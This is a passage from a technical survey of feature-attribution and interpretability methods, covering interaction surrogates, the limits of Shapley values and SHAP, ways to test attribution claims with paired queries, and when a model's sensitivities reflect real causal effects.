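A prompt of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so testing every interaction is impractical. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when an interaction among several features is important, interactions among fewer of those features usually are too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the smaller interactions that left out just one feature were also among the strongest.

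Decision trees find such patterns well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore masks random parts of the prompt, records the model's outputs, and fits boosted trees to them. Boosted trees are a sum of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then rewrites the trees as a sum of interaction terms like those above. Keeping about 200 of these terms gave nearly the same fidelity as keeping them all.

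The tests used four models:

| Task | Model | Features per input |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | Llama-3.1-8B | 64–128 sentences |
| Questions about a paragraph | Llama-3-8B | 256–512 words |
| Matching images and captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

For $n$ features, the number of queries ranged from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$, or 768 to 3,072 for 64 sentences. Fidelity was the $R^2$ on 1,000 fresh masks per input. On average, ProxySPEX's fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso fitted to the same queries. ProxySPEX kept improving with more queries after the lasso had stopped. It also matched the fidelity of SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, with about a tenth as many queries. ContextCite is still more practical when only a few dozen queries are possible.

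*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses interactions to study why small changes in wording affect a model's answers. For instance, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a multiple-choice prompt can make a model choose a different option. The paper treats the words of the question and its options as features and compares the interactions before and after such a change.

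Their surrogate has a term for every subset $S$ of the words. When a term applies only if all its words are present, its size is

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|} \, v(S') ,$$

where $v(S')$ is the log-odds of the correct answer with only the words in $S'$ visible. With these terms, the surrogate matches the model on all $2^n$ masked prompts. With as many terms as outputs, algebra guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the model reasons with these terms. The finding that the strongest 3% to 5% of terms reproduce the outputs closely is more informative, since algebra doesn't guarantee it.

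In one question, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. After a change to the template, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. In general, when the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions reversed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two.

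Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that four factors made interactions more stable: further training on example answers, larger size, worked examples in the prompt, and a dense design, which uses every parameter for each token. All four mainly stabilised interactions among a few words, and interactions among many words remained the least stable.

Part of this instability may come from the formula. An interaction among eight words adds and subtracts 256 outputs. If a template change shifted each output independently by a random amount, the eight-word interaction would typically shift 16 times as much as a single output, and a two-word interaction only twice as much. The sensitivity measure also gives every change of sign the maximum value of 2, however small the interaction. These problems affect the comparison of models less than the claim that a model with an unchanged answer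 has an unreliable internal logic.

### What a deletion changes

These scores all depend on how the method removes text. ContextCite deletes sentences, which also shortens the prompt and moves later sentences closer to the beginning. AT2's ablations leave the words in place but prevent the model from attending to them. ProxySPEX replaces removed features with a mask marker. DistilBERT's training included many such markers, but Llama models weren't trained to fill in masked words, so a prompt with half its words masked is off-distribution for them.

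Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. If the model had answered that Charlie visits San Francisco, part of the second sentence's score would come from this change of reference. Similarly, in their tests on one dataset, deleting all of a document's sentences also removed its title.

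These problems are worse for single words, since a sentence with random words missing is often ungrammatical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that word scores predicted the effects of ablations less well than sentence scores did. They suggest this is because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, or because an answer relies on many more words than sentences.

### A score for one fixed answer

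ContextCite measures the probability of one particular wording. Suppose a model answers "It turns blue" with probability 0.6 and "The colour is blue" with probability 0.3 when a passage is present, and with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 when it is absent. Deleting the passage lowers the log-odds of the first answer by 2.6, a large drop, but the model says "blue" 90% of the time either way. A high score can therefore mean that the passage influenced only the phrasing. To find out whether it influenced the content, the analyst has to let the model write new answers without the passage.

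Fixing the answer can also hide the context's influence. If a context says that a man was born in 1990, a model might answer, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can score each sentence of an answer separately, but it keeps the earlier sentences in place. The second sentence remains probable without the context because the first gives the year of birth. Similarly, a passage that states the answer gets a low score if the model had already learned the answer in training.

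A score doesn't show whether a passage is true, or even whether it supports the answer. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, because deleting it makes the wrong answer less likely. The score also doesn't show how the model used the passage. A model may copy a sentence, misread it or follow it as an instruction, and all three can produce the same score. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes outputs to a model's internal components and weights.

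A separate check is whether the passages that influenced an answer support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring passages for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this predicted which answers were correct substantially better than asking whether the answer followed from the full context. Lack of support from these passages is therefore a warning sign, but support is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because an answer copied from a false passage would also pass the check.

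## How can a surrogate's claim be checked against the network?

A reader who learns that income added to an applicant's score will probably expect a higher income to add more. An attribution doesn't guarantee this, but anyone who can query the network can check by entering a higher income. Researchers have proved that some attributions can fail to predict the effects of such changes, and have measured how well attributions predict them in practice.

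### Attributions and small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's attribution can show how the output responds when that feature changes within some range around the case. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the gap between the case's output and the average output over the baseline:

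$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] .$$

Here $X$ is a random baseline input, or a fixed input if the baseline is a single case. For Shapley values, this is the efficiency property. If a network is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, linearity requires feature $j$ to get the same attribution as it would if $f_j$ were the whole network.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete. Shapley values with conditional replacement aren't linear in this sense, because they can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature whose $f_j$ is zero.

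For a sum of one-feature functions, the two properties together allow only one attribution:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)] .$$

It depends on the value of $f_j$ at the case and on its average value over the baseline, but not on whether $f_j$ is rising or falling at the case. The table compares three functions of a single feature, for the case $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Change in output from $x = 1$ to $1.1$ |
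|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Rises to 2 at 0.5, then falls with slope −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Falls from 3 to 0.5 at 0.5, then equals $x$ | 3 | 1 | −2 | +0.1 |

The function $x$ and the one that peaks at 2 have the same attribution, but increasing the input moves them in opposite directions. The function that starts at 3 behaves exactly like $x$ near the case, yet its attribution is negative.

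The general theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible networks contains functions that follow any chosen pattern inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. As in the table, the proof keeps the function's behaviour near the case fixed, whatever it is, and changes the function further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

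Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the user's lowest chance of being right about any network whose output rises, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the lowest chance for any network whose output falls. The theorem implies that

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each and so does equally well.

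This guarantee concerns the worst network in the class, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead about the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average over functions of the form $ax^n - x$, evaluated at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$ and a baseline in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75. The attribution is then $0.25a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 4, while the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.5. The signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of the functions.

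Bilodeau and colleagues put this share between 25% and 50% whenever the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. That condition isn't enough by itself, because a single baseline input of 0.8 meets it for $n = 2$, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of the functions. Attributions predict local behaviour much better when the baseline is close to the case.

### Tests on eight datasets

The same researchers tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. Average accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 80% for credit approvals and CIFAR-10 photographs to 100% for wine origin. For each of 20 test cases, they made 20 copies in which one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the network's outputs. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature increased the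 output more than lowering it, and if the output varied unusually widely.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which alters a photograph very little.

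The poor result for direction may be due partly to the test's assumption, shared by some published applications, that a larger attribution means the output rises with the feature. For a linear network with slope $a_j$ and baseline $b_j$, the Shapley value is $a_j(x_j - b_j)$, so its sign is opposite to the slope's when the feature is below its baseline. Dividing by $x_j - b_j$ would recover the slope exactly. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which keeps $x_j - b_j$ from being negative, than when it was zero. By the theorem, no way of interpreting the attribution works for every network, but a better one could still help with nearly linear networks.

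### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't apply if the analyst knows that the network is linear, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. They also don't apply to gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes it can fail, as in the earlier example of $x^3 - x$.

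Direct queries work for changes of any size. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether it ever moves by $\varepsilon$ or more within a range of length $\delta$. If it does, the output also differs from its original value in a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ around that point. When this stretch lies inside the range, one random query falls in it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so $n$ queries detect the change with probability

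$$1 - \left( 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta} \right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eleven random queries have a 91% chance of finding the change. Six evenly spaced queries would be certain to find it.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries when ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray each change by 5%. The limit $L$ is also hard to establish for a real network. An analyst who only needs to know about one specific change can avoid both problems with two queries.

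### Disagreement between methods

The evidence that attribution methods disagree with one another comes from experiments. Sarpong and Commey cite these theorems as proof that the methods must disagree, but the theorems don't show this, since two methods could agree perfectly and both fail to predict local behaviour.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, rather than the attribution values.

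Krishna and colleagues measured these kinds of disagreement for LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods:

| Network | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | COMPAS records, 7 features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | News sentences | Most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position |
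| ResNet-18, an image network | Photographs | The rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 |

On both tabular datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a logistic regression. In a separate survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

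Two methods can rank features differently and both be correct. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the case $(0.1, 2)$ and a baseline of zeros. The slopes are 3 and 1, so a gradient ranks $x_1$ first. The Shapley values are 0.3 and 2, so SHAP ranks $x_2$ first. Both results are exact, but the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in a feature, while the Shapley value measures how much the feature's difference from the baseline contributes to the output.

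Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that differences of this kind cause most of the disagreement. They trained a network on 2,000 simulated records in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and compared attributions for 1,000 others. $X_2$ averaged 2. Gradients gave it a value close to its slope of 1 in every case. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave values that averaged about 2, the feature's contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients with an average baseline gave values centred near zero, because they measured how far each record was from the average.

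Changing the baseline can change how features rank within a record without changing the pattern of each feature's attributions across records. For a linear network, it adds the same constant to a feature's attribution in every record, so the attributions from two baselines are perfectly correlated across records even if they rank the features differently within a record. Koenen and Wright found a similar result on the COMPAS data, where the different methods' values for each feature, apart from those of plain gradients, were highly correlated across defendants, although their rankings for individual defendants often differed. Their study covers methods that need access to the network's parameters, but a KernelSHAP regression also depends on its baseline.

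Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two explanation methods explain the same output and use the same features, value function and baseline, and that neither has a large sampling error, before treating a disagreement between them as real. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that explanation methods agree more closely about them. This may make a network easier to explain, but agreement produced by training isn't evidence that the explanations predict the effect of a change.

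### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses sets of features whose values guarantee the classifier's answer, whatever values the other features take, and that lose this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is irrelevant to the answer if it belongs to none of these sets. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM*.

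Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. For the case $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ the output is 0. Holding $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees this answer, and no smaller set of features does, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. They compute the Shapley values by filling in absent features with 0 or 1 at random:

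| Feature | Shapley value | Output after flipping this feature |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.172 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | −0.120 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | −0.120 | 1 |
| $x_4$ | −0.120 | 1 |

The irrelevant feature, $x_1$, has the largest Shapley value. The calculation covers every subset, so this isn't an estimation error. Fixing $x_1$ at 0 raises the average output over all inputs from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value includes that rise even though $x_1$ doesn't affect the output in this case.

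Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one case. For 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value in at least one case. Among individual cases, the rates were about 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are functions that give an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Most of the functions checked are very unlike trained networks, so the percentages don't predict how often the problem occurs in practice.

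Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. The example supports the narrower claim that a ranking by Shapley value can be wrong about which single edit would change the answer. Logical relevance also leaves out useful information. If $x_1$ were 1, flipping $x_2$ would no longer change the output, so someone who plans to change $x_2$ still needs to know the value of $x_1$.

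### Comparing attributions with measured effects

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) borrow metamorphic testing from software testing. It checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer for any single input. They expect a change to a feature with a large attribution to move the prediction more than the same change to a feature with a small one.

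In one experiment, researchers scaled the features, shifted each by the same amount, and compared the order of the attributions with the order of the resulting changes. They used 50 test inputs from each of two datasets, one on Californian house prices and the other on red wine quality.

| Measure | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
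| Top-ranked feature had no more effect than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Ratio of the top two attributions didn't match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions would give a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods carried some information about the measured effects. They were less reliable for features that seemed unimportant, since 26% to 33% of the features with attributions near zero still shifted the prediction or the explanation beyond the set tolerance.

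These figures come from tree models, not neural networks. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 candidate models for each dataset, including some neural networks, but tested only those whose error was within 15% of the best. These were 16 boosted-tree models for house prices, and 16 forests of decision trees and 11 boosted-tree models for wine. When an input shifts, a tree model's output either jumps or stays the same, which may lower the correlation.

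The correlation for SHAP can also be low when its attributions are correct, because a feature whose value is close to the baseline gets a small attribution however steep the slope. The test therefore measures how well an attribution predicts a particular shift, which isn't quite what SHAP is designed to measure. The low correlation still matters to a user who wants to predict such shifts.

### A procedure for checking a claim

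The analyst should first write down the change of interest: which feature changes, from what value to what value, for which cases, and what happens to the other features. For example, "income is important" is too vague to test, but "raising income from £20,000 to £25,000 on a southern applicant's form raises the score" can be tested. The analyst also needs a stated change to choose well among the many published measures of an explanation's quality. Sarpong and Commey report that several popular measures correlate only weakly with each other, and that a method ranked best by one is often ranked worst by another.

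The analyst then measures the surrogate's fidelity on the cases that the claim covers. Since a surrogate can match the outputs well and still predict the changes badly, a better measure uses the changes themselves. For each case $i$, let $\Delta f_i$ be the change in the network's output when the feature moves as stated, and $\Delta g_i$ the change that the surrogate predicts. Then

$$R^2_{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left( \Delta f_i - \Delta g_i \right)^2}{\sum_i \left( \Delta f_i \right)^2} .$$

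A value of 1 means that the surrogate predicts every change exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting no change. The linear surrogate in the earlier hospital example has a fidelity of 0.99, but its $R^2_{\Delta}$ for the drug is 0 because it predicts no change for any patient. Sarpong and Commey describe a published measure called infidelity, which is also based on the squared difference between predicted and actual changes.

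Next, the analyst refits the surrogate with new random seeds and more samples. A claim that holds for only some seeds isn't worth testing further. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. The analyst should also try other reasonable kernel widths or baselines. If the sign of an attribution depends on the kernel width or baseline, the claim has to include that setting.

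The main test is to query the network on pairs of inputs that differ only in the stated feature. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, each pair shows the input effect for that case without sampling error. The average over $m$ randomly chosen cases has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes in output. The results should include the spread as well as the average, because opposite effects can cancel out, as they do in the hospital example.

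An analyst can also use pairs to test a claim that the network ignores a field. If changing the field doesn't alter the output in any of 300 randomly chosen cases, the analyst can be 95% confident that this change would alter it in less than 1% of cases drawn the same way. The network could still use the field in combination with another one, so it helps to repeat the test after changing fields that might interact with it.

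Both inputs in a pair should resemble real cases. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey summarise, showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real records but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. A surrogate fitted on those inputs does not show the discrimination, but editing the sensitive field in realistic records can still reveal it.

Retraining shows whether a finding recurs in other networks trained on the same data. The analyst trains perhaps ten networks with different random starting values, keeps those of similar accuracy, and repeats the paired queries on each. In tests by Spieker and colleagues, when two models had the same top feature, shifting it moved both predictions in the same direction in 98% to 99% of comparisons on house-price data, but only 86% on wine data. Retraining is necessary for someone who wants to learn about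 the data, but an auditor of a single deployed network can skip it, because only that network affects applicants.

The last step is to report the choices that the result depends on. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this. The right-hand column shows how an analyst might complete it for a KernelSHAP study of a lender's network.

| What to report | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| The model, its training and the output explained | Network trained on five years of loans; log-odds of repayment |
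| What counts as a feature, and how the values are displayed | 20 form fields; signed values |
| Baseline | 200 random training records |
| Value function or distribution of altered inputs | Marginal replacement |
| Path or method of sampling subsets | Paired sampling |
| Mathematical properties of the method | Complete and linear |
| Number of samples, seeds and uncertainty | 4,000 subsets, 5 seeds; income 0.30 ± 0.02 |
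| Sanity checks | Attributions changed after the network's weights were randomised |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | $R^2_{\Delta}$ of 0.8 over 300 pairs |
| Known failure modes | Income and postcode are correlated |

The sanity check replaces the trained parameters with random numbers and computes the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they can't be describing what the network learned. Some methods designed for image networks fail this check. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for LIME or KernelSHAP, so an analyst who uses either has to run the check. The checklist has no item for the change of interest, so two studies could complete all ten items and still answer different questions. The analyst should state that change alongside the output in the first item.

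## When does a sensitivity reveal cause and effect in the world?

Paired queries show how a network's output responds to an edited input, but the actual outcome may not respond the same way. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was because hospital policy was to admit asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Adding asthma to a patient's record would have lowered the predicted risk, but if a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of that prediction, more of them might have died.

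Under certain conditions, however, a network's average input effects do equal real-world effects.

### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

The partial dependence of a network on feature $j$ at the value $a$ is its average output when feature $j$ is $a$ in every record and the other features keep their recorded values:

$$\text{PD}_j(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left( a, x_{-j}^{(i)} \right) .$$

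Partial dependence is marginal replacement with only feature $j$ present. The difference between the partial dependence at two values of feature $j$ is the average input effect of changing the feature from one value to the other.

In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a formula for real-world effects, known as back-door adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = a)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = a, X_C = z] \, p(z) \, dz .$$

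Here $X_C$ is a suitable set of other features. An accurate network's output is close to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among people with features $x$. Zhao and Hastie point out that Pearl's formula becomes partial dependence if $X_C$ contains all the other features and the network's output replaces this average.

Take 200 borrowers, half of whom have had a long illness:

| | Low income | High income |
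|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 borrowers, 80% repay | 80 borrowers, 90% repay |
| Long illness | 80 borrowers, 50% repay | 20 borrowers, 60% repay |

Overall, 84% of high earners and 56% of low earners repay, a gap of 28 points. A network that takes both income and illness as inputs, and predicts repayment rates exactly, has a partial dependence of 0.75 at the high income and 0.65 at the low one. The difference of 0.10, or 10 points, is the real-world effect of income if illness is the only confounder.

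If the lender's form has no field for illness, the best possible network outputs 0.84 for high earners and 0.56 for low earners, so its partial dependence on income rises by 0.28. Paired queries would confirm this figure, because it is the network's input effect. The outputs don't show that almost two thirds of the 0.28 comes from illness.

Pearl's conditions for using the formula refer to a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. A back-door path is a chain of arrows linking feature $j$ to the outcome, in which the first arrow points into feature $j$ and the others may point either way. The features in $X_C$ must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of feature $j$. In the example, the only back-door path runs from income back to illness and then to repayment, and including illness in $X_C$ blocks it.

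Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading of a predictive model. The model has to predict well, because otherwise its output isn't close to the average in Pearl's formula. The analyst needs enough domain knowledge to justify a causal graph in which the back-door conditions hold. The analyst also needs suitable visual tools, such as a partial dependence plot together with curves showing how each record's prediction changes with the feature.

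Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with house prices and air pollution, measured by the concentration of nitrogen oxides, in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block all the back-door paths. In a random forest, the partial dependence of price on pollution stays roughly flat until pollution reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then drops. The curves for individual areas drop at the same point, so opposite effects aren't cancelling out in the average. Zhao and Hastie still don't conclude that pollution causes the drop, because pollution may be a proxy for something unmeasured. They also say that their causal assumptions are only their subjective judgement.

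Their data on cars show why the first requirement matters. Three types of model gave small effects of acceleration on fuel economy, but the effects differed in direction. At most one direction can be right for a given range of acceleration, and partial dependence alone doesn't show which.

Statisticians also require overlap, which means that the data must contain the combinations of values that the formula averages over. Suppose that no borrower with a long illness had a high income. The data would then contain no repayment rate for such people, but the partial dependence at the high income would still average over the network's outputs for them. Those outputs could be 0.60 or 0.90 without changing the network's accuracy on real cases, but the estimated effect of income would be 0.10 if they were 0.60 and 0.25 if they were 0.90.

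### A simulated company with known effects

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, because nobody knows the true effects in real data. They trained boosted trees to predict who would renew from eight features, and explained the model with SHAP. They found the true effect of each feature by rerunning the simulation with that feature fixed at different values. The model's features did not include how much a customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer runs into, both of which affect renewal.

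| Feature | Effect according to SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising | Positive | None |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive |

The sensitivities for bug reports and discounts are misleading because a customer's hidden need for the product affects both features as well as renewal. Customers who need the product more use it more, run into more bugs, report a larger share of them and renew more often. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In the published equations, raising a customer's need from 0 to 1 lowers the average discount by about six percentage points and directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal. A six-point discount adds only about 0.02, so the effect of need far outweighs that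 of the discount.

More data or a more accurate model wouldn't correct these errors. Customers with many bug reports really are more likely to renew, so a good predictor should give them a higher probability of renewing. That helps forecast revenue, but it doesn't mean that adding bugs to the product would increase renewals.

The model's sensitivity to advertising is misleading for another reason. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or whose product was recently upgraded. Both features are inputs to the model, so a perfect predictor would not use advertising. But advertising hardly varies among customers with the same usage and time since the upgrade. Apart from a fixed amount for recent upgrades, it is always between 90% and 99% of the usage figure. Because of this poor overlap, the data contain little evidence that advertising itself has no effect.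 Training favours simple models, so the model uses advertising as a summary of the other two features.

The model's sensitivity to the economy matches the economy's causal effect because the simulation draws the economy independently of the other features and of the hidden quantities. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is rare in real data unless the company has run an experiment.

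These results apply to neural networks too. Any model that predicts well approximates the same average outcome for given features, so a hidden confounder distorts a network's input effects just as it distorts those of trees. Dillon and colleagues say the problem with advertising arises in any model with regularisation, a preference for simplicity such as the ridge penalty described earlier. Engineers commonly regularise neural networks with such a penalty or by stopping training early.

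### Double machine learning

When the data include all the confounders, as they do for advertising, double machine learning can estimate the real-world effect. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the feature's actual value. Call the remainder $\tilde{T}$.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and again subtract. Call this remainder $\tilde{Y}$.
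3. Fit a line to predict $\tilde{Y}$ from $\tilde{T}$. Its slope is the estimated effect:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{T}_i \tilde{Y}_i}{\sum_i \tilde{T}_i^2} .$$

For the 200 borrowers, let income be 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low. Among healthy borrowers, the average income is 0.8 and the repayment rate is 0.88. Among those with a long illness, the figures are 0.2 and 0.52. Subtracting them leaves these remainders:

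| Borrowers | Income, $\tilde{T}$ | Repayment, average $\tilde{Y}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, high income | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Healthy, low income | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| Long illness, high income | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Long illness, low income | −0.2 | −0.02 |

In every row the repayment remainder is a tenth of the income remainder, so the slope is 0.10, the correct effect.

In the subscriber data, Dillon and colleagues applied this method to advertising, with the other seven features as possible confounders. The p-value was 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 85% of the time. The method therefore found no evidence of an effect, which agrees with the simulation. It could still miss a modest real effect if the part of advertising that the other features can't predict is small, because the method relies on that part.

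Double machine learning failed for discounts because it couldn't adjust for the hidden need for the product. It estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. It would fail in the same way for the borrowers if the file didn't record illness, giving 0.28 instead of 0.10. A small p-value wouldn't rule out this bias, because it accounts for random error but not for a missing confounder.

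Dillon and colleagues say that such cases need some source of randomness. The best source is an experiment that assigns discounts at random. If that is impossible, the company might randomly encourage some customers to try a feature and compare them with the rest. This is an example of the instrumental-variable method. The company could also compare groups that received a change at different times, or customers just above and just below a cut-off. Each method has its own assumptions, but none requires the company to measure every confounder.

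### Helper variables

A feature can have a large input effect and no real-world effect even without a confounder. Suppose a shipping company wants to predict the weight of a parcel's contents, $Y$. It records the gross weight, $A = Y + N$, and the weight of the empty box, $B = N$. It chooses boxes without regard to the contents, so $N$ is independent of $Y$.

The formula $A - B$, gross weight minus box weight, predicts the weight of the contents exactly. The box's weight has a coefficient of −1, and paired queries would show that entering a box one kilogram heavier lowers the prediction by one kilogram. But the weight of the box is uncorrelated with that of the contents, and packing the same goods in a heavier box doesn't make them lighter. The coefficient of +1 for gross weight doesn't describe a real-world effect either, since taping a brick to the parcel would raise its gross weight without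 adding to its contents.

Statisticians call a helper variable like $B$ a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature. Partial dependence gives the wrong effect for $B$ because the gross weight is an effect of the box's weight, which violates one of the back-door conditions. The gross weight is a collider in the causal graph, meaning that arrows from two other quantities point into it. Among parcels of the same gross weight, a heavier box always means lighter contents, although the two are unrelated across all parcels.

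Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although the doctor said not to. In their simulation, the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U ,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% if the breakfast contained 20 grams of carbohydrate, 21% if it contained 60 grams, and less than 0.1% if it contained 100 grams. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so an accurate model should lower its estimate. Shapley values accordingly give large breakfasts a negative value, which a careless reader might take to mean that they prevent diabetes.

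Colliders also complicate the choice of features to adjust for. Dillon and colleagues advise that adjusting is generally safer when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that don't exist. But adjusting for a collider can create such effects too. Their first step is to exclude features that the feature of interest affects, which would rule out the gross weight. However, Zhao and Hastie give an example of a collider that isn't an effect of the feature of interest, and adjusting for it alone still leaves a back-door path open. Adjusting for all features recorded earlier in time isn't safe either, because they can include a collider.

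Scoring each feature separately avoids this problem, because a suppressor that is independent of the outcome gets a score of zero. But it misses features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is the product of two independent features that are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, neither feature is correlated with the outcome, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe make the same point using features that are 0 or 1, but their example doesn't work as printed, because each of those features is correlated with the product.

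### Direct and total effects

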